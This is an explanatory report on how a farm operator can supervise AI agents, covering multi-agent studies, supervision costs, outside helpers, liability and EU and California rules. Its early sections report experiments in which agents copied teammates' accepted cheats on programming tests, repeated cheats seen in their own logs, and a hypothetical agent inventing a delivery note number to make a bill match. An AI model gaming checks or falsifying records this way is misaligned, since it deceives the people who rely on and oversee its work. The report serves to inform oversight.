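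Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when they were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. The manager agent that approved so many refunds in Anthropic's office shop was similarly ineffective. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, discover that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, the link between these behaviours and the gap was much less clear.

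The same thing could happen on a farm with three agents. One cuts the concentrate because yields have held up, another reduces the feed order to match, and a third blames hot weather for the drop in visits to the milking robot. Each has done its own job sensibly, but the cows are going longer between milkings.

The most reliable remedy in the experiments was for the manager to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the system, and to write a document setting out what the whole system had to achieve. The document alone helped less consistently. The programming tasks included about 30 runs of each arrangement. All the teams ran on Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

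The operator can easily copy this. Her one-page document should rank the goals, with statements such as "No saving on feed is worth a cow that stops visiting the robot." One agent can check the combined result, with the power to stop the others but not to loosen a hard limit. It should report to her, because she is responsible for the result.

Agents that see each other's work can also learn to cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejection reduced cheating but did not stop it. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from an honest agent worked best if they came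 early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the system had not yet labelled, but 82% copied one that it had accepted.

Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a buyer can't assume that one company's agents are always more honest. All the tasks were programming problems, and nobody knows how often cheating would spread among agents that handle bookkeeping or feeding.

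Even a farm with a single agent has reason to take care, because the agent may read its own log. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat as their own earlier work, 72 of 84 repeated it. If an operator finds that her agent invented a delivery note number to make a bill match, she should correct the entry, save a copy for herself, and remove the invented number from anything the agent will read again. Vaid did not test whether removing a cheat stops it from spreading, but leaving it in view is risky.

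The farmer should then restart the agent in a new conversation with her written rules. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. The following week, she can plant another bill with no delivery note and see whether the agent leaves it open.

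## Sharing the supervision with vets, advisers and regulators

Random checks, planted cases and practice by hand each take less than an hour a week, but on the example farm one person has to do them all. Other people could do some of this work, and the law assigns part of it to the companies that make the machines. The evidence on sharing comes from interviews with robot owners, an American trade report and a pilot of AI advice for maize growers in Ghana. None of it concerns an agent that acts without asking, so it is more useful for identifying who might help than for estimating how much harm their help would prevent.

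### Six hours a week

The times in this table come from the routines already described for the example farm. The times for reading the agent's report, running the planted cases, and checking deliveries and back-ups are assumptions.

| Task | Minutes a week | Needed without an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the robot's lists, 5 minutes a day | 35 | Yes |
| Examining four flagged cows a day | 140 | Yes |
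| Testing alarms, plus a share of the four yearly drills | 10 | Yes |
| Checking deliveries and copying records | 10 | Yes |
| Reading the agent's daily report, 5 minutes a day | 35 | No |
| Approving ten unusual purchases a month | 5 | No |
| Matching bills, deliveries and the bank statement | 30 | No |
| Examining ten cows whose alerts the agent held back | 50 | No |
| Doing one of the agent's tasks by hand | 30 | No |
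| Running 20 planted cases once a month | 15 | No |
| **Total** | **360** | |

That is six hours in a week when nothing goes wrong, not counting the daily check on the animals, which the law requires anyway.

The agent accounts for 165 of the 360 minutes. At €25 an hour, that time costs €3,575 a year, and the agent's fee adds €1,800. The agent therefore has to save her just over four hours a week, or the equivalent in feed and other costs, before she gains anything.

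Some operators will need longer. In the Bavarian survey by Bausewein and colleagues, farmers who felt less confident with the robot's lists tended to spend more time on the software and on checking udders. At least a quarter of the farmers spent 20 minutes or more a day on udder checks.

Supervision would still have gaps if the operator worked longer hours. If she sleeps or rests for nine hours a day, nobody is watching the agent for 63 hours a week. If she is ill or on holiday for three weeks a year, somebody else has to do 18 hours of supervision or it doesn't get done. She could spend a whole evening reading a contract and still not know whether a clause is legal. She probably can't tell from her phone whether a stranger is using the agent's login.

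### Who could help, and what they can see

The costs below are assumptions for the example farm, and prices vary a lot between countries.

| Helper | What they can see | What they will probably miss | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet | Cows, treatments, the robot's data | Bills, and anything between visits | €720 for an extra half-hour a month |
| Accountant | Books, bank statements, contracts | Whether the feed arrived | €400 for an hour a quarter |
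| Independent farm adviser | Rations and costs, compared with similar farms | What the agent changed last night | €360 for an hour a quarter |
| Cooperative | Results from many farms with the same agent | What is unusual about this farm | €1,500 for a share in a specialist |
| Neighbour or relief worker | Animals, troughs, machines | Whether a ration or a contract makes sense | €450 for 18 hours |
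| Monitoring service | Whether the system is online, barn temperature | A sick cow | €300 |
| Vendor | Logs and faults from all its customers | The barn | Included in the fee |

If the operator pays for the vet, the accountant, the relief worker and the monitoring service, she spends €1,870 a year, and the agent then has to save her about five and a half hours a week. Her own six hours of supervision hardly shrink, because most of the money pays for work she could not have done herself. She could save more by giving the agent less to do. For example, if it stopped filtering mastitis alerts, she would no longer need to examine ten held-back cows a week, though she would have a longer list to sort through each morning.

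Each helper needs a specific question, since "have a look at the system" will get a vague answer. The accountant can check every agreement that runs beyond a few months. The vet can take the list of cows treated for mastitis since the last visit and see which ones the agent had flagged. At 30 cases per 100 cows a year, the farm has about 20 cases to compare. If the agent flagged 14 of them, its sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and the count leaves out mild cases that nobody noticed. But the check takes almost no effort and can reveal sick cows that the agent missed.

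Vets don't seem to review robot data with farmers much. In the Swedish interviews about mastitis, the exception was a farm with 780 cows, where the vet came every two weeks and went through the data with the staff. One farmer thought vets had no time for it. The researchers suspected that vets might think the same of farmers, but they had interviewed only farmers. A farmer could ask the vet to spend half an hour on the data and offer to pay for the time.

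American dairies seem to use outside help more. According to Bovine Veterinarian's *Data Fatigue*, which draws on an industry report for 2026, 90% of dairy operators use tools to measure their herds, but most leave the analysis to consultants, nutritionists and vets. Use of health-monitoring technology fell by six percentage points in 2026, when only 46% of producers expected to make a profit. The article attributes the fall to a lack of time, but a lack of money would also explain it and would make it harder to pay consultants.

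The cost of such help per cow depends heavily on herd size. A consultant who charges €100 a month costs €1.20 per cow per year in a herd of 1,000, and more than €18 in a herd of 65. Small farms can reduce this difference by sharing a specialist. If 40 farms in a cooperative each paid €1,500, they could employ one for €60,000, and each farm would get about 42 hours of her time a year.

Forty farms could also learn about an agent much faster than one farm could. One operator needs 30 weeks of random checks to show that an agent's error rate is below 1%. Forty farms using the same agent could pool their checks and show it in the first week, soon enough to evaluate a monthly update before the next one arrives. Each farm would still need its own tally, because the agent could work badly on one farm even if the average error rate were low. The specialist could also warn all 40 farms the day one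 of them found a serious fault.

The vendor could do this too, and more cheaply, since it already has every customer's logs, but it has a commercial reason to describe a fault as a misunderstanding. An operator can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to tell her when other customers report a dangerous error.

For security, the helpers should have read-only access, limited to what they need. The vet, for example, doesn't need to see the bank account.

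### An officer between the AI and the farmer

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot project in Ghana that uses an app for reporting crop pests. A farmer sends a photograph, and an AI system drafts advice and checks it against the rules on pesticides. An extension officer, a trained farm adviser employed by the state, approves or corrects the draft before the farmer receives it.

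The officers reviewed 135 reports during training sessions and made substantive changes to 19 (14%). In 16 of the 19, they changed details about the choice or dose of pesticide, such as the name of a product sold locally or the number of millilitres for a knapsack sprayer. In nine, they added safety advice, for example on protective clothing. Few farmers could have made these corrections themselves. Two-thirds of the farmers surveyed had previously bought sprays from a local shop without any advice.

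Thirty officers and 36 farmers also filled in questionnaires. Thirty-four of the farmers agreed that they trusted the advice more because an officer had checked it. Fourteen of the officers agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

These are opinions, and Li and colleagues did not measure yields in the pilot, record how many minutes the officers spent on each report, or include a comparison group of farmers without the app. They also counted a draft as correct if an officer accepted it. Anthropic's paid testers accepted most of the planted dangerous commands, so acceptance is weak evidence of careful checking. If an officer approves drafts without reading them, farmers will trust the advice more than they should because her name is on it. Planting a few wrong doses among the drafts would have shown how many the officers caught.

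The officers have little time for each farmer. They supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, although a few officers with very large numbers raise the average. If each farmer sent one report a season and each check took three minutes, an officer with that many farmers would need 74 hours a season. The system reduces this load by reusing approved advice. When a new report closely matches an old one, the farmer gets the earlier answer at once. This happened in 60% of 1,240 simulated cases.

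Reuse saves a lot of work, but an officer's mistake could reach every later farmer with a matching problem. A dairy farm has the same risk if its agent passes on the vet's standard treatment instructions. The vet should date the instructions and review them at least once a year, and the agent should pass on only the current version.

### Who should answer for the agent's mistakes

Some people would hold the operator responsible for whatever her agent does, because she chose it, decided what it may do, and keeps the money it saves. She also knows things about the farm that a vendor can't, such as which cow limps and which shutter sticks in the cold. Bausewein and colleagues take this view of milking robots, holding that the farmer remains responsible for the final examination of a cow and for deciding whether to treat her. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, the operator would also have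 less reason to check the barn herself.

Others reply that a duty nobody can fulfil prevents no accidents and only determines who gets blamed. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift that should brake by itself but fails to recognise the driver's colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning and no record of what went wrong. They argue that responsibility should rest with those who design, make and deploy such systems, not with workers. This principle gives less guidance on a one-person farm, where the farmer is both deployer and worker.

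The case for vendor responsibility is better when it rests on who can prevent the harm most cheaply. A vendor can build in a minimum fan speed once for all its customers. Otherwise, thousands of farmers each have to think of it themselves, and few of them change the default settings. Design can achieve a lot before any human checks the result. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, only 62% of a model's answers complied with the pesticide rules when it worked alone, compared with 94% for the complete system. (Another AI model did the judging.)

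Defenders of operator responsibility can reasonably reply that a vendor made to pay for every dead calf will lock the settings, raise the price, or stop selling to small farms with old buildings. The operator would then have a safer agent that she couldn't adapt to her barn, or no agent at all. The other side can answer that vendors are far from having to pay for everything, because they often limit their liability to a year's fees.

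Whether the vendor or the operator pays for a mistake should depend on who could have known about the danger, judged it and stopped it in time. If the vendor doesn't tell anyone that an update lets the agent turn off the fans, the vendor should pay. If the operator removes the minimum fan speed to save electricity despite a clear warning, she should pay. If she approves an order for the wrong feed based on a message that left out the product name, they should share the loss. To settle such cases, both sides need a record of the settings, warnings and approvals, and the operator should keep her own copy.

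The law does not always follow this division. The operator must answer to the animal welfare inspector, no matter who wrote the software. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by defective software can therefore claim from its maker without proving negligence. But the directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. A relief worker hurt by a faulty machine could claim under it, but a farmer whose cows died would usually have to rely on her contract or on national law.

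### What the EU AI Act asks of a farmer

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, anyone who uses an AI system in their work is a deployer. This includes the operator of the example farm, but in December 2026 the Act requires very little of her.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires deployers to take measures to support the "AI literacy" of their staff and of others who use AI on their behalf. Deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They no longer have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, and the measures can take account of what each person already knows. The operator has no permanent staff, so the duty mainly concerns the relief worker. The page by the barn door and a drill would be a reasonable start.

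Since August 2026, vendors have also had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that writes to a hay dealer should therefore identify itself as AI without the operator having to ask.

The strict rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and most farm agents are not high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used, and National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Feeding cows, sorting alerts, paying bills and ordering diesel are not on the list. The rules for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. From then on, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions, put a competent person with real authority in charge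 of oversight, and keep the logs for at least six months.

A farmer could most easily come under the strict rules for high-risk systems when she hires, so she should read job applications herself. An agent that compares quotes from silage contractors is probably outside those rules, but one that ranks applicants for a milking job could well be inside them. Her position would be worse if the vendor had never intended the agent for hiring. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, points out that a deployer who turns somebody else's system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. These include technical documentation and a formal assessment, which no family farm could manage. The original vendor would normally have to help her, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one.

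If a bank uses AI to decide whether a farmer personally is creditworthy, the strict rules will apply to the bank and the AI's supplier. Helping her fill in the loan application does not by itself bring an agent under those rules.

A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The July amendment narrowed this group. AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act was not written to protect animals, and its definition of a safety component mentions only the safety of "persons or property". A court might still treat a herd as property.

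### What the machinery rules require from January 2027

The amendment also took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for AI to the EU's rules on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani describe the time until then as a limbo for workers. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* is more cautious, saying the effect will depend on what the new requirements contain. The AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products now start on the same date, so the move itself need not cause further delay. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one published standard, with the rest still in development.

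Other machinery rules take effect sooner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027 to machines newly put on the market and sets requirements for supervising autonomous mobile machines. On a farm, such machines could include robots that weed fields or push feed along a barn. The requirements for mobile machines do not cover a milking robot, because it stays in one place.

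Under these requirements, the maker must provide a way to supervise the machine remotely. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where it is, and an alert when a dangerous situation needs her attention. She may remotely start it, stop it or move it to a safe position only when she can see its working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active. It must also either work inside an enclosed area or be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles.

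This comes close to requiring that the operator can know, judge and intervene in time, and it makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that she can. She doesn't have to watch the machine constantly. But a robot may have to stop wherever the farm's mobile signal fails, so she should test one in the field with the weakest signal before she buys it. She should also ask who gets the alert when she is asleep.

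No comparable rule covers software that orders feed or pays bills. An agent with access to the farm's bank account may have no stop button unless the vendor chose to provide one or the operator asked for it.

### California's driver at the controls

California regulates driverless tractors with a workplace safety rule from the 1970s. The rule says moving self-propelled equipment must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as quoted in Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor’s Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that the rule was a response to field workers being killed and injured in rollovers and when drivers jumped off moving tractors. In a decision published by the State of California, the workplace safety agency Cal/OSHA took the view that the rule covers self-driving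 tractors even though it doesn't mention them.

*Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) reports that the state's safety board has rejected two petitions to change the rule. When Cal/OSHA reviewed the first, from 2019, it found a "dearth of empirical study". The board rejected the second, from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor, by four votes to three in 2022. The rule keeps driverless tractors away from workers, which makes the missing evidence hard to collect, though Monarch gathered some under a temporary exemption. In a later memo, Cal/OSHA allowed driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields.

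The rule may also harm the workers it protects. Coryell describes autonomous machines that use ultraviolet lamps to fight disease in organic vineyards and can replace some spraying. If a person has to direct each machine, fewer growers will buy one and more will keep spraying.

Under the EU's approach, a farmer who works alone could supervise a field robot by phone while she feeds the calves. If California's rule applied to her, she would have to sit on the machine or keep every worker out of the field. It is a workplace rule, so it may not apply to a farm with no employees, but that could change as soon as she takes on a relief worker. A California farmer should therefore ask Cal/OSHA before buying a robot. Other states may have no such rule. In 2022, the board's staff found that federal regulations did not specifically address driverless farm equipment.
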